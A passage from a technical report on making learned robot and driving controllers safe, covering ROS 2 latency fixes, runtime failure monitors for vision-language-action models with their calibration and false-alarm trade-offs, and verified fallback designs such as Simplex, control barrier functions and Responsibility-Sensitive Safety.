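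| Method | Longest measured delay | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Default ROS 2 | 510 ms | 7.1 m |
| PiCAS | 163 ms | 2.3 m |
| PAAM | 79 ms | 1.1 m |

These results are for a set-up with four single-threaded processes. PAAM reduced the longest delay by 85% compared with default ROS 2. The 91% reduction that later papers often quote, from 917 to 83 ms, is the largest in the study. PAAM added less than 0.4 ms to each request, and the critical chain lost no messages.

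The improvement is large, but 79 ms is not a guaranteed maximum. Each test lasted ten minutes, or about 6,000 cycles at ten a second, and the researchers fixed the processor speeds to reduce variation. They also calculated worst-case delays, and in a separate test with eight chains, no measured delay exceeded its calculated limit. But that calculation requires the worst-case time of every GPU task as an input. PAAM can therefore bound how long a learned model waits for the GPU, but not how long the model takes to run.

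Prioritizing tasks doesn't add computing power either. In a separate analysis, Enright and colleagues found that fewer sets of tasks could meet all their deadlines as more work moved to a single shared accelerator. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes other methods that save time by not copying data unnecessarily between the main processor and the accelerator.

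### Remedies and their costs

The most common solution is to combine a slow planner with a fast controller, as Figure does in Helix. This works well for balance and grip, because the controller can correct a slip without waiting for a new plan. It helps less when a person walks into the robot's path. If only the planner can detect people, the robot reacts to them at the planner's speed, even when its motors receive 200 commands a second.

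Issuing actions in batches, known as action chunks, keeps a robot moving while the model computes the next batch. Each chunk must last at least as long as the slowest inference, or the robot runs out of actions. At 50 actions a second, a model that takes 73 ms needs at least four actions in reserve, and one that occasionally takes 300 ms needs 15. Longer chunks make interruptions less likely, but the robot then acts on older information. Developers can replace the rest of a chunk when a new one arrives, but this uses more computing power, and the new actions may not continue smoothly from the old ones.

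Reserving processor time for an important task protects it from less important ones. PAAM, for example, runs its server on a dedicated processor core. The reservation has to cover the worst case, so much of it is usually idle, and the maker has to buy a larger computer or run fewer functions. Lee and colleagues add that engineers need to reserve processing and network capacity together, because a result that is ready on time can still arrive late.

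A watchdog is a timer that triggers a response if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. *Maxwait* (2026) gives the example of an emergency braking system that uses lidar and radar. If the braking program runs only when data arrives, a broken connection can leave it waiting. If a timer triggers the program, it can detect missing data within a fixed time, even when the whole network has failed. It could then continue with lidar alone or start braking. A short timeout leaves more time to brake but causes more false alarms. A watchdog can't detect a wrong answer that arrives on time, so the system also needs the monitors described in the next section.

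Developers can also program the machine to discard outputs that arrive too late. This prevents it from acting on old information but leaves it without a new command. One discarded output may not matter if the previous plan is still valid. At a crowded crossing, however, a car's model may be late several times in a row, so engineers have to decide how many outputs the car can lose before it must slow down.

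Slowing down works better if the car begins braking before the final deadline. Yano and Azumi describe methods that check progress partway through a computation. If perception has to finish within 60 ms for the whole chain to finish within 100 ms, the car can start braking at 60 ms when perception is late, instead of at 100 ms. In the robot example above, those 40 ms correspond to about 10 cm. The drawback is that the car slows down unnecessarily whenever the later stages would have made up the lost time.

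All of these safeguards need a response that works when the main software is overloaded. In the Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, an emergency stop relies on dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own movement. The localisation, planning and control functions needed for the stop run on both the main computer and a second one. If they ran only on the main computer, an overload that delayed the driving model could also delay the stop.

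## Can a monitor tell in time that a learned model is wrong?

A model can produce a wrong answer on time, so developers add monitors that check its inputs, computations or outputs. A monitor is useful only if it warns early enough for the machine to react and rarely raises false alarms.

### Six signals

Suppose a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf. A monitor could use any of these signals.

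| Signal | What raises the alarm | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The camera image is unlike the training images | The model picks the wrong cup in a familiar scene |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the network resemble those from earlier failed runs | A kind of failure absent from those runs |
| Stated uncertainty | The model gives its own output a low probability | A confident mistake |
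| Successive plans | The new plan contradicts the previous one | A steady movement towards the wrong shelf |
| A second sensor | The camera model reports free space where a scanner detects an object | An object that neither sensor can detect |
| Task progress | The cup hasn't moved after 20 seconds | A quick movement that knocks over a glass |

**Inputs.** An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the model's training data. Comparing images pixel by pixel would not reveal this, because a slight shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. Detectors usually compare features instead, which are numbers that a network computes from the image. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, run the VLA's training data through the network once and record the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in its last layer. While the robot works, they measure how far the current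 features x are from that mean:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one feature, this squared Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, squared, so a value three standard deviations away scores 9. With several features, it also increases when the combination of values is unusual. Suppose two features normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, the score is about 4. If one is two above and the other two below, the score is 80, even though each value is just as far from its mean as before.

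**Internal activations.** Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFE* that general-purpose robots often get new tasks, so a monitor that treats everything new as a failure is too strict for them. They trained a small network on a vision-language-action (VLA) model's activations from successful and failed runs to output a failure score at every step. In their data, failed runs of different tasks ended up in the same region of the activation space, which would explain how such a monitor can work on tasks it was never trained for.

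Some VLAs assign a probability to each piece of the action they generate. Gu and colleagues tested four ways of turning these probabilities into a failure warning, scored on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of failed from successful runs. For the VLA OpenVLA on new tasks, the four methods scored between 50 and 54, while two monitors that read the model's activations scored 72 and 73. On a second VLA, the probabilities scored 58 to 69 and the activation monitors 80 and 84. A likely reason for the gap is that the probability reflects how typical an action is of the training data, and a typical action can still be wrong for the situation.

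**Successive plans.** Many VLAs plan more actions than they carry out before replanning. In *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), one VLA plans 50 actions, carries out five and then plans again. The 45 unused actions cover the same period as the first 45 of the new plan, so a monitor can compare them. Seligmann and colleagues measure the difference in gripper position and divide it by the range of the planned movement, because a one-centimetre deviation matters more during a slow insertion than during a wide swing. A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so they also smooth the result, giving each new value a weight of 10%. After a sudden, lasting change, the smoothed score takes seven plans to move halfway to its new level, or 2.8 seconds if the robot replans every 0.4 seconds.

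A monitor can check a camera model against a second sensor, such as a laser scanner. It raises the alarm if the model's estimate of free distance exceeds the scanner's measurement by more than the normal measurement error. The monitor can't determine which sensor is wrong, so the cautious response is to use the shorter distance. Steam or a reflective floor can then stop the machine unnecessarily.

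**Task progress.** A robot can repeat a useless movement smoothly and consistently, which a check for erratic actions would miss. The Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore combines such a check with a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is getting closer to its goal. Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a proposed action will change the scene and estimates the risk in the predicted scene. This can produce a warning before the robot acts, but the warning depends on another learned model's forecast.

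### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and developers have to decide how high it may get before the monitor raises the alarm. Conformal calibration derives this threshold from held-out runs, which took no part in training the monitor. One version, which Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use among others, takes the highest score in each of n successful runs and sorts these values. For an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

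k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 successful runs and a rate of 5%, k is 95. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only the top five are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any network and any distribution of scores.

The calculation assumes the runs are exchangeable, meaning the new run could just as well have been one of the 99. A new task, dimmer lighting or a worn gripper can break this assumption. Retraining the VLA can also break it, because the same image then produces different activations.

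Calibration also takes many successful runs if the acceptable false-alarm rate is low. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 per test on their real robot, so they couldn't set a threshold for a rate below about 7%. A rate of one false alarm in 10,000 runs would require at least 9,999 successful runs.

This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also use Learn-then-Test, a method that needs failed runs as well. It accepts a threshold only if the data support both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. If no threshold passes, the developers at least learn that the monitor isn't good enough for the target.

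### What the experiments found

Podolinsky and colleagues trained a small network as a monitor on the activations of a newer version of Nvidia's GR00T. Their main experiment covered 218 tasks in 2,180 simulated runs, and 1,258 of the runs failed. The researchers labelled the moment when each mistake became apparent and counted an alarm as early only if it came by that moment. They trained the monitor only on the steps before the mistake, because later steps mostly show the aftermath. Other ways of labelling the steps lowered early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

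The table gives averages over 14 versions of the monitor, trained on different selections of tasks. The researchers set the thresholds here with the conformal method above.

| False-alarm target | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught early, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught early, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
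| 30% | 29% | 83% | 57% | 77% |
| 50% | 46% | 92% | 79% | 90% |

The false-alarm rate was close to the target on average for familiar tasks but far above it for new ones. On new tasks, the monitor caught only about a third of failures early at the strictest setting. Learn-then-Test could not certify any useful threshold with a 10% false-alarm limit. With a 20% limit, it certified early detection of at least 35% of failures for seven of the 14 versions and rejected the other seven.

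The same study scores each monitor by the share of failures it catches early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20. A version of the Mahalanobis distance scored 71 on familiar tasks, slightly more than the learned monitor's 68. When the robot had to use a skill absent from the training data, the distance measure dropped to 16 and the learned monitor to 39. On a real robot arm with eight tasks, the learned monitor scored 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on new ones, not much better than chance.

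An alarm counts as "early" even if it comes in the same step as the mistake, so an early alarm may leave no time to react. The monitor adds only 0.12 milliseconds of computation, but it gets new activations only when the VLA runs, which was every 0.4 seconds in the main experiment. An alarm one step ahead of the mistake would leave less time than the half second the robot in the previous section needed just to brake.

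Seligmann and colleagues tested their combination of Mahalanobis distance and plan comparison on six real tasks with two VLAs, using roughly 80 runs for each. They measured the time of the alarm as a fraction of the whole run, counting missed failures as 1, and averaged over thresholds. The average ranged from 0.08 for one VLA on a stacking task to 0.49 for the other on a task with cups. A low average means that the alarm tended to come early in the run, but it doesn't measure how long before the failure the alarm came. The method slowed the VLAs by about 1% to 2%.

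Results for one method can also differ between studies. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that planned actions alone can reveal a failure before it becomes visible. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested the same method in simulation, it scored 13 on familiar tasks and 23 on new ones in one setting, about as low as random alarms. They were testing a competitor's method, and they compared alarms with labelled failure times, whereas ActProbe's own evaluation used the length of the run. This difference in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Developers should test a monitor on their own robot before relying on published figures.

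All these experiments measure task failures, which are often harmless. In the main simulation, the most common failure was choosing the wrong object (37%), and on the real arm it was a failed grasp (57%). If a robot pushed somebody's hand aside and still put the cup on the shelf, a data set labelled by task success would count the run as a success, and the monitor would learn not to raise an alarm. The detection rates above therefore don't measure the share of dangerous situations that a monitor would catch, and they are even weaker evidence for cars.

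### 3.6 needless interventions an hour

Suppose a monitor checks ten decisions a second and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000. At 36,000 decisions an hour, it intervenes needlessly 3.6 times an hour, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. Limiting it to one needless intervention in a 40-hour week would require a false-alarm rate of one in 1.44 million decisions.

False alarms often come in groups. If a reflection typically triggers ten in a row, the 3.6 false alarms an hour would cause about one interruption every three hours. Developers should therefore count interruptions as well as alarms. In the study by Podolinsky and colleagues, the strictest setting in the table interrupted 9% of successful runs on familiar tasks. If each run took 30 seconds, a robot working continuously would stop needlessly about 11 times an hour.

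The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the monitor then misses more failures because some failed runs have lower scores than some successful ones. In the table, lowering the false-alarm target from 20% to 10% reduces early detection on familiar tasks from 73% to 53%.

Developers can also require three alarms in a row before the machine stops, as in the steering example in the previous section. At ten decisions a second, this delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, and a reflection that lasts a second still stops the machine. A more informative signal can reduce false alarms without these drawbacks, which is the main reason to add a sensor. Combining monitors so that any of them can raise the alarm increases false alarms. Two monitors that each interrupt 5% of successful runs can together interrupt up to 10%.

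The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how often the robot fails. More than half of the simulated runs failed, so about nine in ten alarms at the strictest setting were genuine. If a robot fails in one run in 100 and the monitor interrupts 9% of successful runs, only about one alarm in ten is genuine, even if the monitor catches every failure. Operators who get many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off.

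### Silent failures

Some errors trigger none of these alarms. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) defines a silent failure as a case in which the system approves an action that is unsafe in the real situation or that the evidence is too weak to justify. Under this definition, a truck that drives around a corner without evidence that the road ahead is clear has failed silently, even if nobody was in its way.

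In Or's example, a warehouse robot receives an instruction to move to a pallet. Its map is out of date, or another pallet hides part of the aisle, so the aisle looks clear and the model proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions doesn't block the move because the request is harmless, and the motor controller may accept the speed because it treats the map as valid. The system does not check whether its information about the aisle is reliable enough for this movement.

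Such a check can be quite simple. The robot moves at 1.2 metres a second, reacts in 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m.

If only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the robot must not continue at that speed. It doesn't have to stop yet, though, because at 1.0 metre a second it would need only 0.76 metres. (This covers a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards the robot would need more room.)

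Getting the figure of 0.8 metres is harder. If the outdated map shows three metres of free aisle, the same check approves the movement. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that components report an "unknown" or degraded status when their assumptions no longer hold. A perception module would then report the space behind the pallet as unknown instead of free, and the robot could treat it as occupied. But the robot would also have to slow down at every blind corner.

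Monitors that read activations help little here. The VLA receives an ordinary image of a familiar aisle, so its activations look normal and its plans are consistent with each other. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such failures, for example when a robot confidently stops or ignores an instruction.

### When the monitor shares the model's camera

In Stanford Law School's example from the first section, a pallet blocks the one camera that both the driving model and its safety layer use, so both make the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even if only a small share of the driving model's failures are of this kind, they can cancel most of the benefit of a monitor.

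Suppose a model misses one person in 1,000, and the monitor fails to catch one in 100 of those misses. If the two fail independently, the machine misses one person in 100,000. Now suppose that a blocked camera causes 5% of the model's misses and the monitor uses the same camera. The monitor catches none of these, so the machine misses

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006,

or about one person in 17,000. Even if the monitor caught every other miss, the machine would still miss one person in 20,000. Improving the monitor's software can't reduce this any further, but a second sensor could.

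A monitor can also make the same error as the planner when both use the same perception software. In the San Francisco taxi accident that Yang and colleagues describe, a monitor that relied on the planner's wrong classification would probably have approved pulling over. A contact sensor under the car might have contradicted that classification.

Separate cameras don't guarantee independence either. Two networks trained on the same images may both fail to recognise a crouching worker, and two sensors may rely on the same outdated map or faulty clock. Besides additional sensors, Stanford Law School suggests behaving cautiously when something blocks the view, or physically restricting the workspace. A barrier works even when nobody has foreseen what would make both systems fail. Engineers can look for shared weaknesses by covering a camera or loading an old map and checking whether the monitor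 still raises the alarm.

### Learned monitors and simple physical checks

A learned monitor can detect a wide range of errors, such as a poor grasp or a movement towards the wrong shelf. But it is also a learned model, so the problems with specification and evidence from the earlier sections apply to it. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor has 6.6 million parameters and learned from failures labelled by a separate AI model, Google's Gemini, so labelling errors could affect both its training and its test results. When the developers change the VLA, they can retrain the monitor in about seven seconds, but they also need new runs to calibrate it. The calibration sets in the main experiment contained 158 to 209 labelled runs.

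The required detection rate is a bigger obstacle. The car in the earlier ASIL D example brakes too late 10,000 times as often as the hardware target allows. To close that gap, a monitor would have to miss no more than one failure in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the monitor on about 30,000 failures and catching every one in time. The main experiment contained 1,258 failures, and at its strictest setting the monitor caught about half of the failures on familiar tasks.

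A simple physical check compares a measurement with a limit, such as a truck's speed with the highest speed from which it can stop in the distance left. Engineers can read the rule, test its boundaries and calculate how often the hardware running it will fail. The check works whatever task the model has been given.

A monitor that only checks limits misses the many errors that stay within them. For example, a robot can move at a safe speed while handing somebody the wrong medicine. To catch such errors, developers need a monitor that recognises objects, which usually means a learned one.

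Using both makes sense. The simple check protects people from collisions, and the learned monitor reduces dropped goods, failed tasks and how often the simple check is triggered. Seligmann and colleagues say their monitor alone is not enough for safety-critical uses, especially around people.

### What a monitor adds to the safety case

A safety case could claim that the monitor catches at least 35% of task failures by the time they occur and interrupts at most 20% of successful runs. The claim would cover only listed tasks, a fixed version of the VLA and conditions like those in the calibration runs. Learn-then-Test can support it with 90% confidence. The claim is useful evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that people are safe. Zheng and colleagues point out that even a formally verified property of a model provides practical assurance only when it is connected to the requirements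 of the whole system. Here, the developer would have to show which task failures can injure someone and how much warning time each one allows.

The claim also has defeaters, including new tasks, a retrained VLA, a blocked camera and dangerous situations missing from the failure data. Developers can watch for some of these in operation. Needless alarms are easier to count than missed failures because they happen more often and someone has to restart the robot. If needless stops rise from 20% to 30% of successful runs, the new runs probably differ from the calibration runs, and the detection rate is in doubt too. On new tasks in the main experiment, false alarms rose from 9% to 16% while early detection fell from 53% to 35%. A blocked camera may not change the alarm rate, so developers also need to record near misses that came without a warning.

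A simple check supports a narrower claim, for example that the truck never moves too fast to stop within the distance its scanner measures. The safety case can rely more on this claim because it depends on the scanner, the timing and the brakes, which engineers can assess with established methods. With either kind of monitor, the safety case still has to show that the machine can reach a safe state in the time left after an alarm.

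## How can a simpler, verified controller limit a learned one?

When a monitor raises an alarm, something has to bring the machine to a safe state. If engineers can prove that a simple fallback controller will do this, and that it will always take over early enough, they don't need to prove the learned controller safe. This helps a great deal because proofs about neural networks so far cover either small networks or narrow claims.

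### What engineers can prove about a neural network

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses the positions, headings and speeds of its own aircraft and another to advise keeping course ("clear of conflict") or turning left or right. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, so researchers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. Earlier versions of such systems had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests can't rule out bad advice between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks for every input in a given region.

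Each network has 300 hidden nodes. A node is on if the sum of its weighted inputs is positive, in which case it outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once every node's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can handle it. (The Simplex architecture described below is unrelated.) But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by temporarily allowing values that violate the on/off rule and correcting them one node at a time. It considers a node's two states separately only if that node needs correcting repeatedly. After it had done this for about 10% of the nodes, the states of all the others were often determined.

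Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain cases where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For a property about distant, slower aircraft, it produced proofs for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the developers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the property.

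Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate one of these proofs. The proofs also covered only the advice and did not establish whether following it would prevent a collision.

Verification tools have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest that gives each tool a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit for each ACAS Xu problem is now 116 seconds.

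The high success rate says little about a driving model, as a selection of the problems shows.

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within given bounds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a region of encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
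| Indoor robot camera | 0.5–7.4 million | The label stays correct if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label stays correct if selected pixels, from one to all of them, change slightly |

The tools can check broad claims about tiny networks, but for large networks they check claims about slight changes to individual images. Many VLAs have billions of parameters. Networks trained to be easier to verify tend to be less accurate. In one set from the competition, two networks classified 41% and 42% of images correctly, and the tools could prove the answer stable for only 28%. The tools also make mistakes. One gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one.

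Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and more computing power would not change that. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose proving properties of the parts whose correct behavior engineers can specify, and placing those parts around the learned controller while it operates.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running system. It combines an unverified controller that performs well with a verified fallback controller. The key concept is the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the fallback controller can bring the machine to safety without passing through a dangerous state. Each control cycle has four steps:

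1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the machine would be at the end of the cycle if it carried out the command.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the machine carries out the command.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over immediately, while the machine is still inside the region.

Suppose the warehouse truck drives towards a pallet at 1.5 metres a second, with a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. Its fallback controller brakes at 1.6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and has to stop at least 0.2 metres from the pallet. The truck is inside the recoverable region if the free distance is at least

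1.5 × 0.25 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 1.28 m.

When the truck is 1.45 metres from the pallet, the learned controller proposes to keep going. That would bring the truck to 1.30 metres after one cycle, so the monitor allows it. In the next cycle, the same proposal would bring the truck to 1.15 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the fallback controller brakes from 1.30 metres. If the monitor checked only the current position, it would react one cycle later, and the truck would stop 7 cm from the pallet.

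The safety argument works by induction. The truck starts inside the region, every accepted command keeps it there, and the fallback controller works from anywhere in the region. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves, so it holds even if that controller proposes random speeds. Developers can retrain the learned controller without redoing the proof, as long as the truck, the monitor and the fallback controller stay the same.

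The designers also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it took over again as soon as the truck was back inside the region, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. A common solution is to hand back control only when the truck is well inside the region or has stopped.

Finding the recoverable region is often the hardest part. One formula is enough for the truck, but a drone's motion depends on at least twelve quantities, including position, tilt and rates of rotation. A grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ cells, far too many to check. Engineers instead use a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable. This is safe, but it triggers the fallback controller more often.

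The black-box Simplex architecture, a later variant, avoids calculating the region in advance. Before the machine carries out a command, the monitor checks a complete sequence of fallback commands that would follow it. If the sequence ends in a safe state, the machine stores the sequence and carries out the command. Otherwise, it runs the sequence stored in the previous cycle. This makes preparation easier but requires enough computing power to finish the check in every cycle.

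### ASTM F3269 and a system that has saved pilots

Aviation has had a standard for this arrangement since 2017, when ASTM International, an American standards body, published F3269 for unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. F3269 describes how a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can limit a "complex function", such as a learned controller, that developers can't assure by conventional means. These other parts have to meet the strict requirements instead. A company can use F3269 to explain its design to an aviation authority, but the authority still decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

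The best-known system built this way is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery manoeuvre now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the resulting dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

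Here the unverified controller is a person, but the same logic applies to a neural network because Auto GCAS's response doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving. Its record is good evidence that the architecture can work outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence for cars, because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A car has to avoid other moving vehicles, and braking, swerving or staying put can each be wrong.

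### Control barrier functions: the smallest sufficient change

A Simplex switch replaces the learned command completely. A filter based on a control barrier function changes it only as much as safety requires. Engineers first define a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands u that satisfy

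∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and g(x) describes the effect of the command. The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant γ times h. The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly h is allowed to fall. On the boundary h can't fall at all, so the machine can't leave the safe set.

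The filter outputs the allowed command u that minimizes ‖u − u_L‖², where u_L is the learned controller's command. The constraint that defines allowed commands is linear in u, so even a modest computer can usually solve this problem within a control cycle.

Suppose a truck must stay at least 0.2 metres from a pallet. If d is its distance from the pallet, h is d − 0.2. If the command is the truck's speed v towards the pallet, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.2). With γ = 1 per second, the speed limit is 1.8 metres a second at a distance of 2 metres, 0.8 at 1 metre and zero at 0.2 metres. The filter leaves a command of 1.5 metres a second unchanged at 2 metres but reduces it to 0.8 at 1 metre.

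The filter can also change the robot's direction. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction is driving at 1.5 metres a second, and a person is standing 1 metre away, at 45 degrees to its path. The robot is approaching the person at 1.06 metres a second, 0.26 more than the limit of 0.8. The filter removes only this excess, so the robot slows to 1.33 metres a second and turns 8 degrees away from the person.

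The choice of γ depends on the brakes. A truck slowing down along the limit brakes at γ × v. At 1.5 metres a second with γ = 1, that is 1.5 m/s², which the brakes in the example can just manage. With γ = 2, the filter would intervene later and the truck would need to brake at 3 m/s², so it would cross the boundary even though every command satisfied the formula. Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in h and treating acceleration as the command. The filter then commands full braking on the boundary, as the fallback controller does in the Simplex example.

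Finding a suitable h for a complicated machine is about as hard as finding a recoverable region. When several conditions apply at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all, for instance when people approach a robot from both sides. Because the filter makes the smallest immediate change, it may stop a robot in front of an obstacle that the robot could have avoided by taking a slightly longer route.

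### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli driver-assistance company, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car should keep far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front if that car brakes suddenly. It should not cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when another driver ignores it. It should be careful where its view is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. RSS expresses these rules as formulas, so a monitor can check a manoeuvre whatever software chose it.

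For two cars in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max.

The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. If the calculated minimum distance is negative, it is set to zero.

The table shows this calculation for two cars travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of at least 4 and at most 8 m/s².

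| | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car before it brakes | 10.25 m | 21.0 m |
| Rear car while it brakes | 55.1 m | 60.5 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| **Minimum distance** | **40.4 m** | **56.5 m** |

Half a second of extra response time adds 16 metres. When the gap becomes too short, the car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough again.

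If all cars followed the RSS rules and all the assumptions were correct, they would not collide. Under RSS, a car that follows the rules but still gets hit isn't responsible for the crash, which fits the UN draft's wording that a self-driving car must not "cause" collisions. Passengers may be less satisfied with that, since they can still be injured in a crash their car didn't cause.

The result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the rear car could always brake at 8 m/s² too, 12.8 metres would be enough with a half-second response time. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that such models should make about other road users but doesn't prescribe values, so two companies can both use RSS and keep very different distances.

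### When the safety layer uses the learned model

A separate safety layer that can't tell one lane from another may brake unnecessarily for a car parked beside the road. The driving model can usually locate the lanes, but designers normally keep learned output out of a verified layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes when they can make an exception.

This work builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which the safety layer searches lidar data for obstacles with a conventional geometric algorithm. Engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. From this, they can work out the maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the driving model misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop.

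Synergistic Simplex lets this layer use a learned function if no information flows between that function and the obstacle detector in either direction, whether directly or through other functions. Lane detection qualifies because neither it nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. A function that feeds the detector, such as one that cleans up the sensor data, does not qualify because a single error could cause mistakes in both the detector and the layer checking it. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions that use the detector's output, because their analysis doesn't cover the resulting loops.

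With lane information, the car brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther away. The researchers tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying commands the model had given on an empty road. They ran each configuration ten times.

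| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | None | 7 of 10 |

No car collided with the obstacle beside the lane. When the obstacle was in their own lane, both protected cars stopped and never completed the route. In a separate test in the simulator nuPlan, the safety layer passed the obstacle's location to the planner before overriding it, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. TransFuser++ can't accept such information, so the researchers never tested both directions of communication in one system.

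The guarantee applies only if obstacles are stationary or moving away, the sensors work and the lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection adds no new weakness, because a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. This is convincing for a car that drifts out of its lane, but the paper's own analysis shows that Synergistic Simplex is riskier than the older Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. If both detectors are faulty and each fault spreads to the next function half the time, the system fails in 50% of cases with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer.

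Such double failures may not be rare, because in the experiment one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun can impair both functions even if a diagram shows no path between them. Before relying on the lane information, a developer should measure how often the two functions fail at the same time.

### Commands that are safe for now but wrong

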